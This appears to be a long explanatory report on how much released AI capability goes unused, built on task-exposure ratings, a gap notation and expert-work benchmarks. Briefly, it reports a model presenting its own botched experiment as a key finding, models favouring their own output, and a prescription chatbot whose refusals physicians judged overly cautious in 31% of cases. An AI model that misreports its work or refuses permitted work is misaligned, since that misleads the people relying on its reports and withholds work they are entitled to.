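# Estimating how much AI capability is available but not yet deployed

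## What does it mean for AI capability to be available but not deployed?

A deployment overhang is the useful work that released AI models could do but that nobody yet uses them for. AI companies usually call it the capability overhang. Researchers estimate its size by comparing what models can do with what people use them for, and neither is easy to measure. The overhang matters because using these untapped capabilities could change how people work even if no company ever trained a better model.

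Prescription refills are a small, well-documented example. O*NET OnLine, a US government website about occupations, lists "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as one of 20 tasks for medical assistants, who numbered 811,000 in 2024. In a 2023 study of which tasks language models could speed up, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues gave this task their top rating, which means that a model on its own could make it at least twice as fast. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agreed with the rating in a March 2026 study of AI and the labor market, but they had never seen the task in their own records of how people use Claude.

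The law accounts for much of this. State and federal rules limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Matthew Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press, 2026). Utah made an exception under a program that lets state officials waive laws for promising technology, and in January 2026 a chatbot from the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there. It handles 191 common drugs, and only where a licensed provider has already prescribed them. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that over the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians who checked those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The chatbot declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and the physicians thought 31% of those refusals were overly cautious.

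The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt the program. About three months in, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefit, and a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request. So a chatbot can probably do most of the refill work, but almost nobody lets it, and a clinic may not gain much while a doctor still has to review every case. Estimates of the overhang differ a good deal in which of these facts they count.

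### Competing definitions

In January 2026, OpenAI published three definitions of capability overhang within four days. The first, in *AI for self empowerment* (2026), is the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, applied this definition to organizations after that month's World Economic Forum in Davos, Fortune (2026) reported. The second, in OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), compares what AI tools can do with how typical users are using them, rather than with the value captured. The third, in George Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), published the same day as the second, is a gap "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else". Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI's program for governments.

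These definitions can disagree completely. If clerks at an insurance office used a model for everything it can do, but spent the time they saved on longer reports that nobody reads, the gap would be closed under the definition based on typical use and as wide as ever under the one based on value. Osborne's definition measures differences in how much people use AI, so it would show no gap if everybody used AI equally little, however much the models could do.

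OpenAI's measurements mostly follow Osborne's version. The company compares how much computation the model spends on questions from its heavy users (the 95th percentile of subscribers to one paid plan) and from its median user, and finds a ratio of about seven. It concedes in a footnote that this is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the true ceiling of what the tools can do. A more serious problem is that the proxy can move the wrong way. If the heaviest users doubled their useful work with AI tomorrow and everyone else's use stayed the same, the ratio would double even though slightly less capability would be unused. If a much better model came out and nobody had tried it yet, the overhang would grow but the ratio would stay at seven. OpenAI also sells computation, and heavy consumption is weak evidence of useful work. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made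 that point when he distinguished activity from value in a June 2026 talk, recorded in Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*.

In September, Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI at work, defined the gap in *The Overhang* (2026) as the difference between what these models can do and "what almost anyone is doing with them". This definition does not use heavy users as the benchmark, because on this view they fall short too. Mollick is a heavy user himself, and he did not know that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could operate the 3D modeling program Blender until it did so while making a trailer for his book. If someone who tests these systems for a living can miss a capability, no group's usage shows everything the models can do.

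Of the four definitions, Mollick's seems to best describe what people care about. But it has no unit, and OpenAI's first definition has a similar problem because nobody can subtract money earned from a list of things a model can do. To get a number, researchers need something they can count for both available and deployed capability.

### Tasks as the unit

Most estimates count tasks. For the United States, the tasks come from O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), the government's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. Its *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 short descriptions, each belonging to exactly one occupation. Those for medical assistants include drawing blood and chasing unpaid bills. A task is "core" if it scores at least 67% for relevance and at least 3.0 for average importance, and "supplemental" otherwise.

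The catalogue's limits affect every estimate built on it. Its release notes, *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, report that it covers 923 occupations in detail and rates tasks for importance, relevance and frequency. These ratings don't give hours, so anyone who wants to know how much of a job a task takes up has to estimate it. The ratings also go out of date, because each main release from 25.0 to 30.0 updated them for only 78 to 100 occupations. At that rate, a full update takes about ten releases.

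A deeper limit is that the catalogue describes work that people are already paid to do. Mollick had GPT-6 Astra turn Zork, a text adventure from 1977, into a 3D game, and had another model reconstruct Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues. He estimates that each project would have taken people weeks. Hardly anyone would have paid for that work, so neither project appears in any list of existing tasks, and a count of those tasks misses this part of the overhang.

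### A notation for the gap

Number the tasks in an economy $i = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Four quantities describe each one:

- $w_i$ is the share of all paid working time that goes to the task. The shares add up to 1.
- $c_i$ is whether a released model can do the task, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes).
- $v_i$ is whether using the model would pay, again from 0 to 1, after counting the costs of checking, errors, price, integration and legal limits.
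- $u_i$ is how far people already use AI for the task, from 0 (never) to 1 (wherever they could).

The gross gap is the share of work that models could do and that people do not use them for, before anyone asks whether it would be worth it:

$$G = \sum_i w_i \, c_i \, (1-u_i)$$

The net gap counts only the part where using AI would pay:

$$N = \sum_i w_i \, c_i \, v_i \, (1-u_i)$$

Suppose a medical assistant had only four tasks. The numbers here are invented.

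| Task | $w$ | $c$ | $v$ | $u$ | Gross gap | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update medical records | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Schedule appointments | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Authorize drug refills | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Draw blood | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 1.00 | | | | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Models could do 60% of this job and people use them for 19% of it, which leaves 41%. Refills account for 10 points of that 41, and their $v$ is 0 because the law forbids using models for them. If the state changed the law and let the software run with only occasional checks, $v$ for refills would rise to 1 and the net gap would rise from 0.31 to 0.41, with no change in any model.

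The 0.41 is the share of working time spent on certain tasks. The share of time that AI would save depends on how much faster each task gets. Readers of exposure studies often confuse the two, and the difference can be large. If AI halved the time each of these tasks takes, it would save about 0.2 of working time, not 0.41.

Multiplying averages can overstate the gross gap. In the example, average capability is 0.60, average use is 0.19, and the gross gap is 0.41. Multiplying 0.60 by the unused share, 0.81, gives 0.49, which is too high because it assumes that people spread their use evenly over all tasks, including those that models cannot do. People use AI almost entirely for tasks it can do. Anthropic found that 97% of the tasks it saw in Claude's usage fell into categories that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible. Where that holds, the gross gap is close to average capability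 minus average use. The net gap cannot be estimated this way, because averages don't show which tasks are worth using AI for.

Each method of studying the overhang estimates one of these four quantities. Task ratings and tests of models on experts' work estimate $c$. Work on elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show more of what it can do, measures how much $c$ rises with better prompts and tools. Surveys and usage logs estimate $u$, and studies of costs, errors and legal barriers help estimate $v$. Few studies measure more than two of the four for the same tasks, so most published figures for the gap combine numbers that different people collected for different purposes, sometimes years apart.

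Of the four, $c$ may be the hardest to pin down, although it sounds the simplest. Whether a model can do a task depends on the software around it, which engineers call a scaffold or harness. Many programmers saw Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, as a leap. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) credits changes to the harness, Claude Code, more than the model itself. Someone who tested the model without a harness would have underestimated $c$ for many programming tasks.

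### What the overhang is not

Older writing on AI often uses "overhang" to mean a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines this as a situation in which the world has already built enough computers to run powerful AI in large numbers before anyone has written the software for it. Once one such system exists, there could be a great many. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a close variant, in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Both depend on an invention that has yet to be made, whereas a deployment overhang consists of AI that is already on sale but not yet in use. In the notation, a hardware overhang makes a sudden jump in $c$ possible, while a deployment overhang shrinks as $u$ rises with $c$ held fixed.

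The two can even move in opposite directions. Thompson argues that AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, use so much computation that the industry needs all the data centers it is building. If so, there may not be enough hardware for everyone to make full use of today's models, and part of the deployment overhang would remain until more chips were available.

The definition also excludes models that a company has trained but not released. They may be very capable, but no clinic or insurance office could use them. If a developer releases a model only to approved customers, its abilities count toward $c$ for those customers but not for anyone else. In the refill case, by contrast, the model is available to anyone but a law prevents its use, so that work counts toward the gross gap but not the net one. The line between available and unavailable is a bit arbitrary, since a developer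 can quickly lift a restriction, and the measured overhang would then suddenly grow.

Any new release has the same effect, because it raises $c$ on tasks where nobody has had time to raise $u$. The size of the gap therefore depends on how quickly models improve relative to how quickly people adopt them. Thompson argues that the leading AI companies have overhangs because models improve so quickly, and that slower improvement would shrink these overhangs. But they would shrink only if adoption continued in the meantime. It probably would for a while, though some of today's adoption surely happens because people want the newest release.

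### Why the size matters

Mollick claims that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, the new OpenAI and Anthropic models of September 2026, are "already enough for transformative impact in large sections of the economy". If he is right, large changes would still come even if all further training stopped, and governments that watch only the next generation of models are missing some of them. His evidence is mostly demonstrations like the Zork game. They are impressive, but he chose the projects himself, knew the subjects well enough to catch mistakes, and says that the models need proper guidance to do weeks of work reliably. The demonstrations are good evidence that $c$ is high for a skilled user, but much weaker evidence about $v$ in an ordinary office.

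They also leave open how fast the change would come, because neither formula includes time. If the net gap of 0.31 from the example closed over 15 years, about 2% of working time would shift to AI each year, a pace that retraining and retirement might absorb. If it closed in two years, the figure would be over 15% a year.

There are reasons to expect the overhang to shrink slowly. Scott, who also thinks that models are more capable than their current uses, warned against assuming "crazy fast deployment everywhere", because organizations, legacy software and trust change slowly. In November, Mollick (2026) wrote in *The Organizational AI Gap* that, according to executives he had talked to, almost every company had a few teams of two or three people who had become ten to a hundred times more productive, and the rest of the company was struggling to cope with them. These are anecdotes from firms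 that adopted AI aggressively, and the multiples are impossible to check. Still, they suggest that the overhang shrinks quickly in a few teams and hardly at all in the rest of the company.

Other parts of the stock could be deployed quickly. When a state removes a legal barrier, it does so for every clinic there on the same day. Doctronic has already talked to regulators in Arizona, and its co-founder says that Texas and Wyoming have waiver programs like Utah's. Utah chose to go in stages, with doctors reviewing every renewal at first, then a 10% sample, then random cases, but another state could skip these stages. A small stock deployed within a year in a single occupation could harm its workers more than a much larger stock deployed over decades across the whole economy would.

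## How much work do task ratings say AI could speed up?

Most estimates of $c$, the capability side of the gap, come from people or models rating whether a language model would speed up each task in O*NET. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) established this approach. It estimated each job's theoretical exposure, the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up substantially. Its ratings date from early 2023, around the release of GPT-4, but economists still use them to measure capability in estimates published in 2026.

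### The 2023 rubric

A task counts as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a worker needs for it by at least half at equal quality. Quality is equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters pictured a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful model. That model handled only text, took in about 2,000 words at a time and knew no facts from the past year unless the user supplied them. The raters chose among four labels:

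- E0: the model would not halve the time, or the work would get worse. Tasks that need a lot of contact in person belong here.
- E1: the model would halve the time on its own, through an interface like ChatGPT.
- E2: the model alone might not, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would.
- E3: the model would save significant time if it could also read and create images. The analysis treats E3 as part of E2.

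"GPTs are GPTs" calls its threshold of 50% time saved somewhat arbitrary. The researchers set it high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of raters' estimates. In their own trials, the threshold corresponded closely to whether a model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. This makes it more reasonable to use speed ratings as a rough measure of capability.

The human raters were the authors and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They mostly rated broader "detailed work activities" that O*NET links to tasks, 2,087 in all, usually without knowing which occupations were involved. One activity, carrying out sales or other financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks in person and an online merchant who emails confirmations. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks in that year's O*NET, each paired with its occupation, using a version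 of the rubric that the authors had reworded to bring its answers closer to human ratings.

The people and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task is E1 for 80.8% of tasks. The people gave E1 to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%, so they would have agreed on roughly 75% if each had assigned the label at random at those rates. The published figures imply that both gave E1 to only about 5% of tasks, and that only one of them did for another 19%. The two averages are therefore nearly the same but mostly refer to different tasks. Compared with chance, agreement was much better on the looser question of whether a task is exposed at all, with or without added software, at 82.1% against about 50%.

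### Three weightings

Let $E_1$ be the share of an occupation's tasks with the label E1, and $E_2$ the share with E2 or E3. Eloundou and colleagues combine them in three ways:

$$\alpha = E_1, \qquad \beta = E_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_2, \qquad \zeta = E_1 + E_2$$

"GPTs are GPTs" treats α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound, and mostly reports β, which gives half weight to tasks that need added software. The half weight is an unmeasured allowance for the extra investment that software needs. In most of the paper's occupation scores, tasks that O*NET lists as core count twice as much as supplemental ones.

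Here are five of a medical assistant's tasks. Four were rated by hand under the 2023 rubric, and the fifth, drug refills, has its published rating.

| Task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draw blood | E0 | Needs hands |
| Chase unpaid bills | E1 | Mostly short letters |
| Authorize drug refills | E1 | Published rating |
| Schedule appointments | E2 | Needs a link to the clinic's calendar |
| Update medical records | E2 | Needs access to the records system |

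With equal weights, α is 40%, β is 60% and ζ is 80%. The refill label is doubtful because one of the rubric's examples puts an allergist's prescribing in E2, on the grounds that a person still has to make the final decision. If refills are also E2, α falls to 20% and β to 50%, while ζ stays at 80%. Under the original labels, β would also fall to 50% if drawing blood were the only core task of the five, because core tasks count double.

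The choice of weighting makes less difference for some jobs than for others. The human raters gave survey researchers an α of 75.0% and a β of 84.4%. Those scores are consistent with 16 equally weighted tasks, of which 12 are E1, three are E2 and one is E0, and ζ would then be about 94%. Across occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree, the averages are 23% for α, 47% for β and 71% for ζ, so moving from α to ζ roughly triples the estimate.

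β is also easy to misread. An occupation whose tasks are all E2 scores 50%, and so does one where half the tasks are E1 and the rest are E0. In the first job a model on its own would not halve the time for anything, and in the second it would do so for half the tasks.

### The headline shares

| Weighting | Share of tasks, human raters | Share of tasks, GPT-4 | Workers with half or more of their tasks exposed |
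|---|---|---|---|
| α | 15% | 14% | 3% |
| β | 31% | 35% | 19% |
| ζ | 47% | 56% | 49% |

Eloundou and colleagues also estimated that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed. That figure uses β, so an occupation meets the 10% threshold if software built on a model could speed up a fifth of its tasks, even if the model alone could speed up none. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science* in 2024, estimated that 1.8% of jobs have over half their tasks affected by models with simple interfaces. The share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is included.

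The weighting that best matches a deployment overhang depends on the year. In 2023, much of the software that E2 ratings assumed had not been built, so α came closest to what released AI could do and ζ was partly a forecast. The rubric's examples of this software include programs that summarize long documents, look up recent facts online or search a company's files. Products now do all of these, so much of what ζ added in 2023 belongs in $c$ today.

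### The 2023 ratings in 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began sorting occupations into four levels of AI exposure in 2026. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the levels combine five sources, including the 2023 ratings, and the three theoretical sources all describe AI as of mid-2023 or earlier. BLS uses only the rank order of occupations, so its levels would be unaffected if every rating were too high, but the error would matter a great deal to anyone measuring the gap between available and deployed capability. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, also uses GPT-4's β scores from 2023 as its main measure of exposure to language models.

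The old ratings also affect measures of use. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) points out that Anthropic's observed exposure counts a task only if its 2023 β score is at least 0.5. If the raters wrongly gave a task E0, it is missing from the measures of both capability and use, so comparing them can't reveal the mistake.

Mouchel and colleagues at MIT had seven open-weight models re-rate all 18,796 tasks in a recent version of O*NET. The models judged how exposed each task was to a 2026 agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. Each model had to split a task into steps and label it by the step that takes the most time, so that one easy step could not decide the result. Their main index shows fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings if E2 gets its usual half weight, but more if only E1 counts. Most of the difference between the old and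 new labels is in E2. Whether exposure has grown or shrunk since 2023 therefore depends on the weight for E2, which Mouchel and colleagues call a choice that no data can settle.

That main index has a drawback for measuring an overhang because it combines the seven models' scores to track Claude usage, and only 7.6% of the matched tasks showed any. Some unused tasks have less influence on the fit to limit this problem, but fitting a capability score to usage still tends to remove the unused capability. The paper's other released version, which isn't fitted to usage, is better for estimating $c$.

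### Measures built on conversations, tools and simulations

Three newer measures replace the expert's guess with some other evidence. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used about 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to some of 332 work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries, that O*NET uses across occupations. The applicability score of occupation $i$ is

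$$a_i = \sum_{j} h_{ij}\,k_j\,s_j$$

where the sum covers every activity $j$ that makes up at least 0.05% of usage, and

- $h_{ij}$ is how important the activity is to the occupation,
- $k_j$ is the share of its conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task, as judged by a language model, and
- $s_j$ is the share in which Copilot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.

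An activity with an importance of 10%, a completion rate of 80% and a scope share of 50% would add 0.04 to the score. The final score is the average of two such scores, one for what users were trying to do and one for what Copilot did.

Media and communication workers score 0.38, computer occupations 0.29, and home health aides and nursing assistants 0.04. A score of 0.38 doesn't mean that AI can do 38% of a journalist's work. The paper uses a 0.05% cutoff because it separated occupations well, and warns that the absolute scores depend strongly on that choice. Oddly, baggage porters, bellhops and concierges score higher (0.30) than lawyers and judges (0.17). One likely reason is that the data come from a free consumer chatbot, which people mostly asked for information, rather than from specialized legal software.

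Activities cut across jobs, which is useful for measuring an overhang. If salespeople get good results when Copilot explains technical details, that counts toward every occupation that involves explaining technical details, including those where nobody has tried it. This overstates $c$ where success in one job doesn't carry over to another, and understates it for anything that few people have asked a chatbot to do. Average scores rose over the nine months, mainly because people used Copilot for a wider range of work, so some of the apparent growth in capability was probably growth in use. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since classified about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's workplace version of Copilot, where writing dominates.

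Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, a project based partly at MIT, started from products. They catalogued over 13,000 AI tools and had language models work out which job skills each tool covers, with people reviewing the results. A skill counts as automatable if a tool exists that a language model can use for the relevant tasks. Weighted by wages, such skills come to 11.7% of the US labor market, or about $1.2 trillion by the authors' calculation. (They put the whole market at over $9.4 trillion, and 11.7% of $9.4 trillion is closer to $1.1 trillion.)

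They contrast the 11.7% with 2.2%, or $211 billion, which they call the visible tip of the iceberg. Both numbers are estimates of capability, but the 2.2% covers only technology occupations. It does not measure how much of that work AI does today, so the difference between the two numbers is not the amount of undeployed capability.

The index requires a tool that already exists, which fits the definition of an overhang better than E2's imagined software, but a tool can exist without working well. The paper calls the index an upper bound because it assumes that skills AI has shown in one occupation transfer to others, and also conservative because it leaves out abilities that nobody has yet packaged into a product. These assumptions affect the figure in opposite directions, so it isn't really a bound either way. The paper's main check against real usage doesn't help much, because it tests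 the 2.2% measure rather than the 11.7%. When states are sorted into three groups by that measure and by Claude usage, 69% fall in the same group on both.

EconEvals, a set of tests from Stanford and the University of São Paulo, comes closer to observing AI at work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a worker for each task, with an invented employer and work history. The simulated worker lists the steps of the task and how many minutes each takes. It then sees one sample request with a chatbot's answer, and estimates how many minutes a similar chatbot would save on each step. EconEvals runs each simulation three times and takes the median. A chatbot attempts part of each task, but no real worker does the task with and without help, and the time savings are still a model's guess.

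In one example, a simulated programmer expects a chatbot to save 25 of the 45 minutes it takes to outline the core algorithm, but only 10 of the 45 minutes it takes to read through the existing code. Over all eight steps, the expected saving is 115 of 290 minutes, or 40%, before a filter removes steps that belong to other tasks.

By this measure, chatbots could save at least 25% of the time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. When Wan and colleagues applied a conventional rubric that other researchers had updated for newer models, they got 68.7%. For taking restaurant reservations, for example, the conventional rubric gives a time saving of 80 to 100%. The simulated host, who has to update a waiting list and call people back, expects to save at most 25%, because the chatbot isn't connected to the restaurant's systems. Eloundou and colleagues had used much the same task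 as an example of E2, which β counts as half exposed.

| Source | AI considered | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | Text-only model, early 2023 | Tasks that take half the time or less | 14–15% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | The same model with imagined software and image tools | Tasks that take half the time or less | 47–56% |
| Chopra and colleagues | Tools available in 2025 | Wage value of skills that tools cover | 11.7% |
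| Wan and colleagues | Chatbots without agent tools | Occupations where at least half the tasks take at least 25% less time | 46.6% |

The 47% that human raters gave for ζ and the 46.6% from EconEvals don't confirm each other, because the first is a share of tasks, while the second is a share of occupations and uses a lower threshold for time saved.

### Which way the errors run

All these methods have weaknesses, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction.

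The definition of exposure makes the estimate of $c$ too high. If a model halves the time a task takes, a person still does the rest, so models can't necessarily do the 47% of tasks rated as exposed. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) instead has a model rate whether a frontier system could perform each task to a professional standard. Among cognitive occupations, its scores correlate at 0.80 with the 2023 ratings, so the two measures rank those jobs in a similar order. The correlation doesn't show how much smaller the share of tasks would be if only those a model could complete were counted. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) separately rates the time AI could save, whether it could finish a subtask alone, and whether people keep a lasting advantage. Separating these is sensible, but the final score averages all three and so loses the distinction.

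The 50% threshold can make the estimate too low as a measure of total time saved. The programmer's 40% saving would not count under the 2023 rubric, even if every programmer in the country could achieve it.

Missing context mostly makes estimates too high. O*NET describes a task in a sentence or so, which leaves out details such as customers who are there in person, confidential files and old databases that only one person understands. In EconEvals, the most common obstacle to saving time was physical work, but privacy rules and companies' private systems also ruled out many tasks. Some of these obstacles belong in $v$, whether using AI would be worthwhile, so the simulation partly measures the net gap. Context alone also doesn't explain the drop from 68.7% to 46.6%, because the conventional rubric assumed stronger abilities than the chatbots showed.

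These methods also treat a job as a set of independent tasks. BLS warns that its five sources don't account for bottlenecks between tasks. If a report can't go out until a manager has read it, writing it in half the time may not get it out much sooner. Counting tasks can also give minor parts of a job too much weight. When Eloundou and colleagues did not weight tasks by importance, they noticed that barbers came out as fairly exposed.

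The share of jobs rated as highly exposed depends heavily on which model does the rating. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports ratings of British jobs by nine frontier models that used the same rubric, tasks and weights. The share they rated as highly exposed ran from under 0.1% to 38%. The models agreed much more on how the jobs ranked, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.74 to 0.92. Averaging over many models makes the ranking steadier, but it can't remove a bias they all share, such as a tendency to give too much weight to what AI companies write about their products. Human raters may share that bias. Those in the 2023 study worked with these models, not in jobs such as nursing or accounting. GPT-4's agreement with them is weak confirmation because its instructions had been tuned to match human labels.

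Agreement between indexes can also be misleading. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) introduces a newer exposure measure that correlates with β at 0.91 to 0.92 across occupations. When physical tasks are left out, the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43. Both measures give physical work such as bricklaying low exposure scores, but they agree much less about office work, where most of the overhang is.

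Model ratings are probably too high, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4's ratings gave a ζ nine points higher than human ratings did. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) found that raising the setting for randomness in a model's answers from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of its labels. When the models received news articles, research abstracts and facts about working conditions, fewer than 1.6% of labels changed, and industry scores moved down toward actual Claude usage. The paper concludes that models without such evidence exaggerate time savings. That may be true, but the gap between ratings and usage doesn't show it, because even perfectly accurate capability ratings would exceed usage if people were slow to adopt AI.

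The age of the 2023 ratings, by contrast, makes them too low. The rubric described a model that couldn't read a long report, look anything up or see an image. Today's agents can do all three and also operate ordinary office software, which is why the 2026 ratings by Mouchel and colleagues show more direct exposure. An α of 15% is almost certainly too low now. ζ is less outdated because it already assumed added software. It is probably the best of the three 2023 figures for the share of tasks that current AI could speed up substantially, though it is too high for the share that AI could finish alone. But even ζ covers only software that raters in 2023 found easy to imagine, and none of the rubric's examples was an agent that works through a long job by itself.

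EconEvals dates from July 2026 but has a similar gap because it covers only chatbots. Its simulated restaurant host saves little time because the chatbot can't update the waiting list or send the messages. An agent with access to the booking system could do both.

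## How well do models perform experts' work when tested?

Task ratings depend on people imagining how a model would perform. Researchers can get more direct evidence for $c$ by giving a model a real assignment and grading its work, but the results are still hard to turn into one number. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, did at least as well as paid professionals on 41% of the freelance projects in one test. In another, it met about 82% of the quality requirements on average, but none of its work was good enough to use without changes.

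### Work compared with a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these tests to the task ratings, because it also starts from a list of what people in each occupation do. Its 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220, cover most of the listed work activities of 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task comes with a deliverable made by a human expert, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Graders from the same occupation compare the expert's deliverable with the model's without knowing which is which, and either prefer one or call it a tie.

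The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. In the first round, in autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at just under 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released that December, scored about 71%, according to *rl environments and rl for science* by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries.

That score is now several model generations old. The results tables in OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs a version called GDPval-AA, but it rates models against each other rather than against experts, so its ratings can't be used to update the 71% figure.

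People often take 50% on GDPval to mean that a model is as good as an expert. That would be right if graders never called a tie. Suppose they call a share $t$ of comparisons a tie, and that model and expert are equally good, so that each wins half of the rest. The model's score is then

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

The score counts ties as well as wins, so if a fifth of comparisons are ties, a model as good as the experts scores 60%, and so would a second human expert. GPT-5.2's 71% is higher than an equally good model would score if fewer than 42% of comparisons were ties. It probably beat the experts on average at these tasks, but by less than the 21 points between its score and 50%.

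*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, also compares models with professionals, but on 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid for. The projects include architecture, 3D modeling, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. In one, the client wants a design that re-creates an existing engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone.

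The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as what the paid professional delivered. It also describes the standard as quality that a paying client would accept. These standards are a bit different, because a client in a hurry might accept slightly worse work than a professional's best.

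When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed six of 240 projects (2.5%). Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that by July 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

With 240 projects, chance could move the 41.3% by about six points either way, so the increase since July is far too large to be explained by chance. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, concludes in the review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that this gain alone shows the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible. That seems right for this kind of work. A client who switched from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 could hand over about twice as many projects, and hardly anyone had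 switched on the day of release.

### Work held to an employee's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. In *how close is ai to taking my job*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho first proposed picking tasks people do regularly, having AI attempt them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. AI failed every task he tried, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

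The larger version is called the Epoch Automation Reports. In the first round, from October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

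Epoch's researchers graded the models' work by hand against the rubric they would use for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

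Two examples show what the missing 35% can contain. In one, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader could give it credit for running the experiment and writing it up, but the report would have misled a reader who trusted it. In the other, Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphics but made a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

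The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or decide what was worth finding out. Hong and colleagues point out that the 65% may consist largely of the easier requirements, so it doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to automation. A person still has to find and fix each mistake, and finding a wrongly set limit in someone else's experiment can take longer than setting it correctly.

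In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two that had just come out. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, though the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model's general benchmark score was therefore a poor guide to how well it did Epoch's work.

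On research tasks, Hong found that the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to have a model check its own work. The one partial success was in analyzing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not of an employee.

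A model could plausibly average 82% and still produce no acceptable work if acceptable work must meet every requirement. If a task has $n$ requirements and the model meets each one independently with probability $p$, it meets all of them with probability $p^n$.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 14% | 1.9% |
| 97% | 74% | 54% |

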